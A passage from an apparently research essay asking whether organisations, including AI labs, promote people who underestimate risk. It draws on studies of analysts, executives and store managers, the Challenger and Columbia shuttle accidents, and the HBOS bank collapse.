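| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |

The market rewarded both accuracy and optimism. The table is not proof that optimism mattered more, because the 90% figure is imprecise, with a standard error about half the estimated effect. It is also an increase from a small base, from under 3% a year to about 5%.

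Brokerage houses promoted the most optimistic analysts but did not clearly penalise the least optimistic. If labs work the same way, their leadership could become more optimistic even if they never dismiss or demote anyone for being worried.

The average forecast tended to be higher than the earnings that companies went on to report, so an analyst who was usually more optimistic than average was usually further from the truth. The optimism and accuracy scores had a correlation of about −0.18. Brokerage houses rewarded accuracy, but they also rewarded optimism, which tended to make forecasts less accurate.

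Optimism helped analysts' careers more when their employer had more to gain from it. On average, only about 3% of the companies an analyst covered were recent underwriting clients of the analyst's employer. For an analyst who covered no clients, being in the most optimistic tenth lowered the yearly chance of moving down by 1.7 percentage points. A five-point increase in the share of clients made that reduction three points larger. Inaccuracy also hurt analysts' careers less when they covered more clients. Both findings are significant only at the 10% level.

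The pattern also changed during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Before 1996, being among the least accurate tenth raised the chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points, but from 1996 to 2000 it raised it by only 4.6. Optimism lowered the chance of moving down by about two points in the earlier period and about four in the later one, but this change is significant only at the 14% level. Hong and Kubik interpret these results as a sign that brokerage houses lost some of their discipline about objective research when promoting shares became more profitable.

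Hong and Kubik illustrate the process with a case from the financial press. Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch who relied on valuation models, could not accept the figures technology companies' managers gave him. He left, and the bank hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow the managers' projections. The shares Blodget had championed later collapsed, but Merrill Lynch then gave him the highly coveted assignment of covering Microsoft. On this account, the bank's forecasts became more optimistic without either man changing his view.

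The statistics cannot show whether optimistic analysts believed their forecasts. Some probably did, while others may have noticed what got people hired and raised their figures, which would be incentive distortion. Both can happen at once, because when employers promote sincere optimists, other analysts can see that optimism helps their careers.

### From earnings forecasts to risk estimates

An analyst's errors become known within a year, when the company reports its earnings. The average analyst covered about nine companies a year, so an employer could check nearly 30 forecasts from three years of work. Even so, analysts benefited from being optimistic.

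Someone who assesses rare catastrophes has no comparable track record. Even 28 releases without an accident would be only about 1.3 times as likely if the risk per release were 1 in 1,000 as if it were 1 in 100. An employer who wanted to reward accuracy would have almost no evidence of who was accurate, so little would offset any reward for optimism.

Other features of the analysts' market may not carry over to AI labs. Brokerage houses wanted high forecasts because these helped persuade outsiders to buy shares. A lab's managers read its internal risk assessments themselves, and they have their own reasons to want to know about a danger, such as avoiding a lawsuit or a failed product. The parallel is closer for a published risk report, which customers, investors and regulators also read. Analysts also had hundreds of possible employers, while very few companies train frontier models, so there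 are fewer job moves that could sort assessors by how much risk they see.

Employers may also punish people for standing out in either direction. Hong and Kubik describe a 2000 study they did with Amit Solomon, which found that young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after making bold forecasts. This kind of pressure would work against newcomers who are either more or less worried than their team, so it tends to preserve whatever the team already believes.

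### Overconfident executives and inattentive boards

In *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs*, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) found that companies with overconfident executives tend to appoint a chief executive from inside, and that companies appointing from inside are more likely to pick a more confident candidate. Overconfident executives were especially likely to get the job where the board was entrenched or busy. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that such boards may mistake luck for skill when a confident executive's gamble pays off. A board that examined how its executives had achieved their results could more often tell luck from skill.

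They measured overconfidence using the executives' stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. When the share price has risen well above the fixed price, an executive can exercise the options, sell the shares and invest the gain elsewhere. Someone who keeps holding the options is betting heavily on a single company, and counts as overconfident. Measures of this type usually follow work by Malmendier and Tate (2005).

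However, executives may hold options for reasons other than overconfidence. They may have good private information about the company, want to delay a tax bill, or have a high tolerance for risk. Options also become valuable only after the share price has risen, so the measure may partly pick out executives whose companies have done well, and that success could itself lead to promotion. Even an executive who is too confident about the share price may have a realistic view of accidents. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about selection for low risk estimates.

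Confidence may also help people advance before they have results to show. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) cites research by Anderson and colleagues (2012) suggesting that overconfident people can appear more competent than people who really are competent. If so, a manager who says firmly that a model is safe may impress a promotion panel more than one who gives a range for the risk and explains why that range could be wrong.

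### Why feedback does not always cure overconfidence

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) tested whether managers at a chain of food and beverage stores became less overconfident when they regularly found out how well they had done. Every quarter the chain ranked its store managers, paid bonuses according to rank and sent everyone the full rankings. The median bonus was about 22% of base pay for the quarter, so managers had good reason to pay attention.

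Late in 2015 the researchers asked 239 managers to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. They compared the answers of the more experienced managers with a statistical prediction based on each manager's results over the previous eight quarters. By this standard, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% were underconfident. Managers with more than two years of experience were no more realistic than newer ones.

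The managers also had to recall their rank in an earlier contest, about two months after receiving the results. Those who had finished near the top remembered accurately. Overall, 56% recalled a rank more than ten places better than their real one, while 24% recalled one more than ten places worse. Managers who remembered their rank as better than it was were about 20 percentage points more likely to make an overconfident prediction, even after the researchers controlled for actual performance.

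Huffman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people distort their memories to keep a good opinion of themselves. If so, exposing errors would do less than expected to correct the selection for optimists. A manager whose gamble failed may remember it as a near success and approach the next decision just as confidently. A written forecast kept by someone else is harder to misremember.

The study did not examine promotion, and in some respects it gives the selection hypothesis little support. Overconfident managers performed neither better nor worse overall, although they tended to have higher profits and lower customer service scores. They were not significantly more likely to stay with the company. Promoting on overall rank would therefore not have tended to favour them, though promoting on profit alone might have. The managers were also judging their own rank, not the chance of an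 accident, and people can overrate their work without being careless about danger.

### Selection among proposals

Organisations choose between plans as well as between people. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people tend to forecast a project from its own details (the inside view) and neglect the record of similar projects (the outside view). Kahneman had seen this happen in a group designing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in the field, then recalled that about 40% of comparable groups had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The group carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

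When plans compete for money, the ones with the most optimistic forecasts look best, so they are more likely to win. An organisation could still pick the best plan if all were equally optimistic, but when some are more optimistic than others, it suffers from something like the winner's curse, even if most of the proposals it received were realistic. People whose plans win funding also gain a budget, staff and a chance to show their ability, so by choosing plans, an organisation can end up choosing people too.

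Kahneman and Lovallo also see a benefit in over-optimistic forecasts. People are often too timid when they consider one gamble at a time, and such a forecast can lead them to take a risk worth taking. Shareholders in Goel and Thakor's model gain from moderate overconfidence for much the same reason.

Flyvbjerg (2009) applies the idea to public works in *Survival of the Unfittest*. He argues that the projects that get built are often those whose promoters most underestimate the costs and overestimate the benefits, rather than the best ones. In his sample of 258 transport projects, costs exceeded estimates by an average of about 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, after adjusting for inflation. New railways carried, on average, about half the passengers that planners had forecast. He attributes much of this to promoters who deliberately misstate their figures to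 win approval. That would be incentive distortion followed by selection of the most distorted plans.

Critics dispute both the data and the explanation. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) object that the projects were not a representative sample, and that comparing final costs with an early budget counts the cost of later design changes as overruns. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reply that final costs should be compared with the budget politicians used to make their decision. That is a reasonable baseline for studying selection, since a plan can only win approval on the figures available at the time. But if a government later adds two stations to a railway, the extra cost does not show that the first estimate was too low.

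*Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that an effect like the optimizer's curse can make approved projects cost more than forecast on average, even if the forecasts are unbiased. An average overrun is therefore evidence of selection, but it does not show that anyone lied or was unusually optimistic.

A lab that looked only at the releases it had approved would have the same difficulty. To find out whether its assessors were biased, it would also need to know how accurate their estimates were for the releases it held back.

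### When organisations reward accuracy

Brokerage houses did reward accurate analysts. Hong and Kubik found that an analyst's career depended on accuracy relative to others who covered the same companies, while the absolute size of the errors had no clear effect. Some companies are harder to forecast than others, so an error reveals little about an analyst's skill unless others have forecast the same company. Employers are therefore more likely to reward accuracy when several people answer the same question and the correct answer is known soon enough to affect their careers. A lab could create these conditions for some of its work, for example by having several assessors predict a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities before anyone runs the test. But skill at such predictions may not carry over to judging the chance of a catastrophe.

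It also helps if the people who rely on a forecast have some influence over the forecaster's career. Professional investors lose money when analysts are wrong, and their votes in the magazine poll of the best analysts can greatly increase an analyst's pay. Members of the public would suffer most from an underestimated AI risk, but they have no such vote on the people who estimate it.

Even an organisation that could identify its most accurate employees might not want them. Kahneman wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want." *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. In its model, an employer hands a decision to an employee who has private information and somewhat different aims. The employer chooses among candidates who trust that information to different degrees. An accurate employee is the best choice only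 if the expected gap between what the two want stays the same whatever the information shows. If that employee would respond too weakly to the information, the employer prefers an overconfident one, who will respond more strongly.

In one of Espitia's examples, the director of a nuclear power plant hires a risk manager. Both want strong precautions when the danger is high, but the manager wants fewer than the director when it is low. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be low or high. The director wants 4 units of precaution when it is low and 10 when it is high, while the manager wants 2 and 10. The manager sees a reading of the danger that is right 80% of the time.

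After a reassuring reading, an accurate manager chooses 3.6 units, while the director would have chosen 5.2. After an alarming one, the manager chooses 8.4, while the director would have chosen 8.8. In the model, the harm to the director grows with the square of the gap, so one large gap and one small one are worse than two medium ones. The director does best with an underconfident manager, who treats the reading as if it were right only 72.5% of the time. This manager chooses 4.2 and 7.8, each 1 unit below the director's choice.

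Underconfidence here means distrusting one's own information, which is different from being pessimistic. An underconfident manager relaxes less after good news but also reacts less to an alarm, and on average takes the same precautions as an accurate manager. Hiring underconfident managers therefore spreads the shortfall evenly but does not reduce it. To reduce it, the director has to change what the manager gains from taking precautions. If the director can also pay a bonus for choosing a particular level of precaution, the best bonus in this example cuts the shortfall from 1 unit to 0.5. Removing the rest would cost the director more than it is worth.

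## What happens to a warning as it moves up an organisation?

Even when an organisation promotes people without regard to how much danger they see, its leaders can still underestimate the danger. Leaders rarely examine a danger themselves, so they depend on reports from below, and the people writing them may soften bad news, summarise it or leave it out. The American space shuttle is an unusually well documented case, because two long official investigations examined who knew what.

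The shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that NASA, the US space agency, flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board.

### Two estimates a thousand times apart

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman described how widely NASA's engineers and managers disagreed about the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

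The higher figure was based on past failures. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of these failures happened on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. With special care over parts and inspection, the risk might fall below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

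NASA officials rejected this method. In a safety analysis from February 1985, they argued that the shuttle differed from other rockets because it carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. The officials also preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities, but NASA's engineers judged the risk to be far higher than its managers did.

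In a lecture on the investigation, Feynman (1987) recalled asking three engineers and a manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of the shuttle's main engines. The engineers all answered about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then added "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

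Four slips of paper are a small sample, and not all engineers were so worried. Feynman's appendix also gives estimates for the engines of 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. The manufacturer's engineers were closer to NASA's managers than to its engineers, so the gap was not simply between managers and engineers.

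Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. NASA changed the shuttle after Challenger, and two losses are too few to measure the risk precisely (the data fit anything from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19), but they are enough to rule out the managers' figure.

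Before Challenger, the shuttle's flight record could not have settled whether the managers' or the engineers' risk estimate was right. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, which was only 1.27 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers'. Feynman pointed to other evidence. A machine that fails once in 100 flights will usually show faults and near-failures along the way, and the shuttle had shown many.

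In his appendix, Feynman suggests two reasons for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure government money, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they did not communicate with their engineers. In his lecture he combined the two. NASA had promised Congress a shuttle that would be implausibly cheap and fly implausibly often, and its leaders could repeat these promises more honestly if they avoided hearing about the engineers' difficulties. He admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong. If he was right, the incentive led the leaders to avoid learning about the risks, so the estimates they gave could be sincere and still too low.

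### How damage became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle at launch. Each was made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments. In *The Cause of the Accident*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss of Challenger to the failure of these seals in a joint of the right booster.

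Some engineers had seen the weakness more than eight years earlier. The commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* describes a 1977 test in which pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing, which loosened the seals. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, which supervised Thiokol's work, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The first warned that a hot gas leak could be catastrophic. The commission found no reply to either memo.

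In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, regards the response to this damage as the critical decision. The engineers thought they had found the cause and fixed it, and the next flight seemed to confirm this when it came back undamaged. They had accepted a departure from the design, which became the precedent for accepting more.

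Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers found evidence that the booster was not performing as predicted, analysed it, and reclassified it as acceptable. *System Effects*, Vaughan's earlier comparison of the two accidents, explains why the danger was hard to recognise at the time. A flight with damage might be followed by one with less or none, and some severe incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. When damage became frequent, it began to look like normal operation. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle could fly with these flaws.

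The standard of safety shifted accordingly. On one flight, a ring burned through a third of its radius. In an earlier test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its builders did not intend the beam to crack at all.

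He found the same pattern in the main engines. Under the original rule, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Then turbine blades began to crack, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. It also began to count only a complete break as a failure, which reclassified cracking from a flight safety problem to a maintenance problem.

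These changes of definition also affected what senior managers heard. In 1982 Marshall accepted that it could not rely on the secondary ring as a backup, and in 1985 it placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the seals. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials two levels above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers, according to the commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. Projects had to report every anomaly to the programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, but Mulloy's project no longer classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that was supposed to alert Aldrich.

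### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint quickly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. That evening, 34 people at Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida discussed the problem by telephone.

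Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. More soot had leaked past a primary ring on that flight than on any other, but soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked, and Vaughan found that some of the engineers' hurriedly prepared charts contradicted the 53-degree limit. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall who had received a copy of the 1979 memo, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

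Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

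Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that the boosters were ready to fly. That night he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he could not. Shifting the burden of proof in this way can reverse a decision even if nobody's risk estimate changes. If everyone thinks a seal has a 10% chance of failing, the launch is forbidden when engineers must prove it is safe but allowed when they must prove it is dangerous.

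When the conference resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. According to Vaughan, Thiokol's engineers did not know that many people at the other sites supported them and were preparing to cancel the launch, and those people did not know that the engineers still objected. The warning then lost more of its content at each step up.

| Time | Who told whom | What they passed on |
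|---|---|---|
| 8:45 p.m. | Thiokol's engineers to Marshall's managers | Do not launch with the O-rings below 53°F |
| 11:00 p.m. | Thiokol's managers to Marshall's managers | The cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive; launch |
| 11:30 p.m. | Marshall's managers to Aldrich | Bad weather for the ships that recover the boosters; apparently nothing about O-rings |
| 5:00 a.m. | Marshall's managers to their centre's director | Some people at Thiokol had objected to the cold, but the issue was resolved |
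| 9:00 a.m. | Team responsible for the mission | Ice on the launch pad; apparently nothing about O-rings |

Four key officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said the launch would not have gone ahead if he had known. Mulloy maintained that the problem belonged at his level and that his team had resolved it there. The commission's *The Silent Safety Program* notes that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

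Lovingood, who later gave Feynman the figure of 1 in 100,000 for the engines, was one of the more cautious managers that day. He told his superior, Stanley Reinartz, that they should not launch if Thiokol kept objecting, and suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz decided not to alert him. A manager with a very low estimate of general risk may still take a specific warning seriously, so we can't infer how people will act from such figures alone.

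### What recurred with Columbia

After Challenger, NASA reassigned some of the managers responsible for the flawed decisions, and others retired early. It also let engineers take part in every level of prelaunch review, gave astronauts a larger role in management, and promised to put safety before the schedule.

Seventeen years later, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank just over a minute after launch and hit the left wing. NASA (2013) reports that nobody noticed the strike until a routine review of photographs the next day. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere two weeks later, heat got into the damaged wing and destroyed the spacecraft.

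Foam loss, like O-ring erosion, was an old problem. The design required the tank to shed no debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that debris damaged more than 300 of Columbia's protective tiles on the first shuttle flight in 1981. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known this would happen. Once the shuttle had flown safely, NASA treated foam damage as routine maintenance, much as it had treated cracks in turbine blades.

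During Columbia's last flight, NASA staff asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit. Spaceflight Now reports that the board counted at least eight other missed chances to find the damage. According to Vaughan, the mission's manager dismissed some requests because they had not come through the proper channels. Others failed because taking pictures would delay the next launch and there was supposedly "nothing we can do anyway".

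The board considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It criticised NASA for relying on past success instead of testing, and for a structure that "stifled professional differences of opinion". These findings closely match Vaughan's account of Challenger, but they don't independently support it, because NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) states that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report comparing the two accidents.

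In a note to her comparison of the two cases, Vaughan observes that O-ring erosion had produced a trail of memos from worried engineers, while foam had not. Before Columbia's last flight, the engineers who worked on foam already thought the danger from it was low, so NASA's leaders could have listened to everyone below them and still have heard little alarm.

### Why people soften or withhold bad news

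Psychologists were studying the reluctance to pass on bad news long before Challenger. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Rosen and Tesser (1970) gave participants a telephone message telling someone to call home about good or bad news. Participants were more willing to reveal what kind of news it was when it was good. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The participants were not to blame for the bad news and had no career at stake, so the effect does not depend on fear of a boss.

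Ambition can make the information that managers pass upward less accurate. In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read compared managers' ratings of how difficult their problems were with their superiors' ratings of the same problems at three American companies. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurately the superior understood those problems, particularly when the manager did not trust the superior. A company that promotes on merit alone may therefore get poor information from its most ambitious staff, because they don't want to appear to be struggling.

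*Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) examines why whole organisations, rather than just individuals, stay silent about problems. It argues that senior managers often fear criticism and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralise decisions and give staff few ways to comment on them. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless and risky. Their silence looks like agreement, so the managers have no reason to change their minds.

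In 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from various industries, and 85% recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a complainer. The sample was too small to show how common this is in general. Silence also doesn't fully explain what happened at Thiokol, where Boisjoly and Thompson objected forcefully and were overruled. It is a better fit for what happened afterwards, when the conference resumed and nobody at any of the three sites spoke.

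Warnings can also fail because they do not match what an organisation believes is dangerous. Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), based on British accident inquiries, describes an "incubation period" in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard build up unnoticed or misunderstood. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. Earlier slides had occurred and local people had complained, but the coal industry associated danger mainly with work underground. By Turner's account, the O-ring problem incubated for more than eight years, from the first worrying test to the accident.

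Turner's method makes such warnings look clearer than they were. After a disaster, investigators search the files for signs of it, but nobody searches as thoroughly in organisations where nothing went wrong. Vaughan notes that every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, so the O-rings were one worry among many. To know how well a manager could have recognised the fatal problem, researchers would also need to study warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

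An organisation may also reassure itself with a plan. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that organisations use to claim control over a disaster without evidence that the plans would work, usually because nobody has relevant experience. One of his cases is the plan for large oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. It covered a spill of 200,000 barrels, although nobody had ever shown that a spill that large could be cleaned up at sea. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 260,000 barrels there. The first equipment took more than twice as long to arrive as planned, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

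Clarke does not think the planners were necessarily lying. Such documents can persuade the people who write them as well as regulators and the public. The safety analysis that declared the shuttle's success "necessarily" close to certain resembles a fantasy document because it replaced a record of failures with a statement about how crewed flight was supposed to work.

### Did NASA select for low estimates?

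The presidential commission blamed particular managers. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer, and that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. This explanation implies that better managers might have prevented the accident.

Vaughan used the commission's own records, which include more than 9,000 pages of interviews, and later interviews with key people. She came to a different conclusion, that the managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In her account, they followed the usual procedures, including NASA's demand for quantitative evidence, and those procedures worked badly in an unprecedented situation. Thiokol's engineers followed them too, by deferring to their superiors once the decision was made.

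Vaughan also doubts that people hid the O-ring problem from NASA's leadership. In *System Effects*, she writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring and foam problems, and that the question was how they defined the risk. Leaders depended on the project's own engineers for analysis, and each level of review mostly added support for the conclusion it had received. She calls this "structural secrecy". Her claim that everyone knew is hard to reconcile with the fact that Mulloy's superiors did not know about his waivers, unless "knowing about" the problem means only knowing that some erosion occurred.

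Lund's change of mind is the clearest evidence against selection as the explanation for that night's decision. He gave opposite recommendations as an engineer and as a manager, a few hours apart, so nobody had replaced a worried decision-maker with a calmer one. He could reverse his recommendation without changing his risk estimate, by changing his view of where the burden of proof lay.

NASA replaced the managers after the 1986 Challenger accident, but much the same pattern returned. The Columbia board said, in a passage quoted by Spaceflight Now, that retirements, resignations and transfers alone could not solve the agency's problems. Even so, two NASA administrators asked Vaughan why it would not help to replace the engineers who had tried to prevent each accident but backed down when managers opposed them.

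Risk estimates can fall as they move up a hierarchy even if promotion doesn't favour people with low estimates. Suppose each of four levels of management believes it has resolved 30% of the serious concerns it receives, and passes on the other 70%. Only 24% of the original concerns reach the person at the top. If many of the other concerns were not really resolved, that person will underestimate the risk, and so would a more cautious replacement, who would receive the same filtered reports.

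This does not show that selection was absent at NASA. Vaughan did not compare the risk estimates of people who were promoted with those of people who were passed over, and the new managers had worked within the same system as the old ones. Selection may also have started after the accident. Thiokol reassigned Allan McDonald, its senior representative at Kennedy, after he told the commission about the engineers' objections. It put him in charge of redesigning the joint only after members of Congress protested.

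The same caution applies to claims that executives at AI labs are out of touch with the risks. If their estimates are lower than their staff's, the cause may be selection or poor reporting. A lab could check by giving both groups the same raw test results and asking for new estimates. If the gap closed, that would suggest poor reporting, but if it remained, that would suggest selection, incentives or a real difference in judgement.

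### Organisations built to hear bad news

Part of NASA handled bad news well. Feynman found that an independent group checked the shuttle programmers' software for errors, acting like a hostile customer. The programmers treated any error the group found as serious and studied how it had arisen. The group had found only about six in the history of the programme. It worked under the same agency and much the same budget pressure as the booster project, which suggests that NASA's problems with the boosters were avoidable. But managers had recently proposed cutting the tests as unnecessary, so the software's good record was becoming a reason to test it less.

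In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where even the most junior person on deck can halt flying if they see a danger. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) describes how a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a formal commendation the next day.

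The sailor was rewarded for speaking up, even though his report was costly and embarrassing and he may have caused the problem. This reverses the incentives behind organisational silence. Weick and colleagues see such organisations as preoccupied with failure. These organisations treat a small error as a sign of a wider weakness, and in an emergency they let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

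Vaughan compares NASA with American air traffic control, which has had a better record even though, like NASA, it has faced tight budgets, staff shortages and schedule pressure. Controllers work close together, argue constantly about who can accept the next aircraft, and have a union. Since the 1990s they have had a legal right to help design new technology. When officials merged two control centres into a badly designed new room near Boston, controllers and managers redesigned it together.

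The comparison cannot show that these habits alone explain the difference. Air traffic controllers handle standardised aircraft every day, so they soon find out when a method works badly. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had only 24 flights of an experimental vehicle to learn from.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan questions whether a good safety record proves good management. The American military had never started a nuclear war by accident, but Sagan found a series of near-misses in its control of nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing a fence. A faulty alarm at a base in Wisconsin then sent pilots running to nuclear-armed aircraft, believing that war had begun. Sagan also found that organisations often failed to learn from such events, because the people who reported them had reasons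 to protect themselves. Researchers who choose organisations to study for their clean records may therefore credit good habits for what was partly luck.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct an error. If so, better reporting would reduce the danger but could not remove it. Boin and Schulman (2008) argue in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* that NASA could not simply copy high-reliability organisations. Those organisations know which events they must prevent and refuse to operate outside conditions they understand, whereas part of NASA's purpose was to explore conditions it did not yet understand.

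## Did firms that saw the least danger get ahead before past disasters?

Commercial disasters are a better test than the space shuttle accidents, which reveal little about how a market treats a cautious organisation because NASA depended more on Congress than on customers. If there was selection for low risk estimates, the firms that saw the least danger should have gained on their rivals before the disaster, and staff who saw more danger should have left or lost influence.

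### HBOS and its risk managers

Halifax and the Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form the British bank HBOS, which collapsed in October 2008. HBOS lent heavily against property and borrowed much of the money from financial markets, which stopped supplying it during the financial crisis. Until then, the strategy had looked successful. According to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official inquiry by the British financial regulators FCA and PRA, the merger brought double-digit profit growth in all but one year up to 2006. Analysts remained positive until at least early 2007.

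In September 2007 the HBOS board heard that some rivals had effectively stopped lending in sectors such as property. The bank's corporate lending division planned to take advantage of their absence, and its loans grew by 22% that year. HBOS gained ground by continuing to lend, but its rivals may not have stopped out of fear. They had relied on selling their loans to investors and may have run out of buyers.

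HBOS also encouraged optimism among its executives. It appraised them on ten traits, none of which concerned risk. One was optimism, and the bank defined an optimistic executive as someone who "Believes the unbelievable and conveys to all around a real sense of heroic optimism". Only three of the twelve executive directors who served from 2005 onwards had significant experience of corporate banking, and all three had gained it by taking risks rather than managing them.

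Three people in turn served as group risk director, none for more than 18 months. Two had never worked in risk management, and the third had little experience of credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay. The chief executive, James Crosby, told the regulator that the first of them, Jo Dawson, needed to do well to use the job as a "launch pad for a more senior role". A risk director who hopes for promotion has a reason not to antagonise the executives she is supposed to challenge, whatever she thinks of their plans.

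The best-known dissenter is Paul Moore, who headed regulatory risk at HBOS in 2004. That November the bank made him redundant and chose Dawson for the new, more senior post, although she would have to oversee a sales operation she had previously run. Moore told the regulator, then the Financial Services Authority (FSA), that he had lost his job for doing it well and that the retail division resisted challenge. HBOS asked KPMG, its own auditor and a firm where Moore had once been a partner, to investigate. KPMG interviewed 28 people, concluded that Moore's poor relationships with colleagues were a key factor in his redundancy, and found no evidence that the bank had let him go for doing his job "too well".

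The FCA and PRA judged the choice of KPMG inappropriate even by the standards of the time, but they thought the investigation was comprehensive and noted that Moore had not initially objected to KPMG. His account and KPMG's could both be true, because challenging colleagues strains relationships. A bank that removes managers for getting on badly with sales staff will tend to lose the managers who challenge sales staff.

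However, HBOS did not dismiss Moore for predicting its collapse. He complained about the retail division and said he got on well with the other divisions. According to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions alone would have made the bank insolvent.

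In March 2005 Angela Smith, who oversaw financial and operational risk, gave the FSA a broader warning that senior managers attached little weight to improving risk management in the business. She had been a candidate for the post that went to Dawson, and FSA staff noted that this might explain why she was so negative. Being passed over had made her less credible, so selection can weaken people's warnings as well as their careers. She left later that year.

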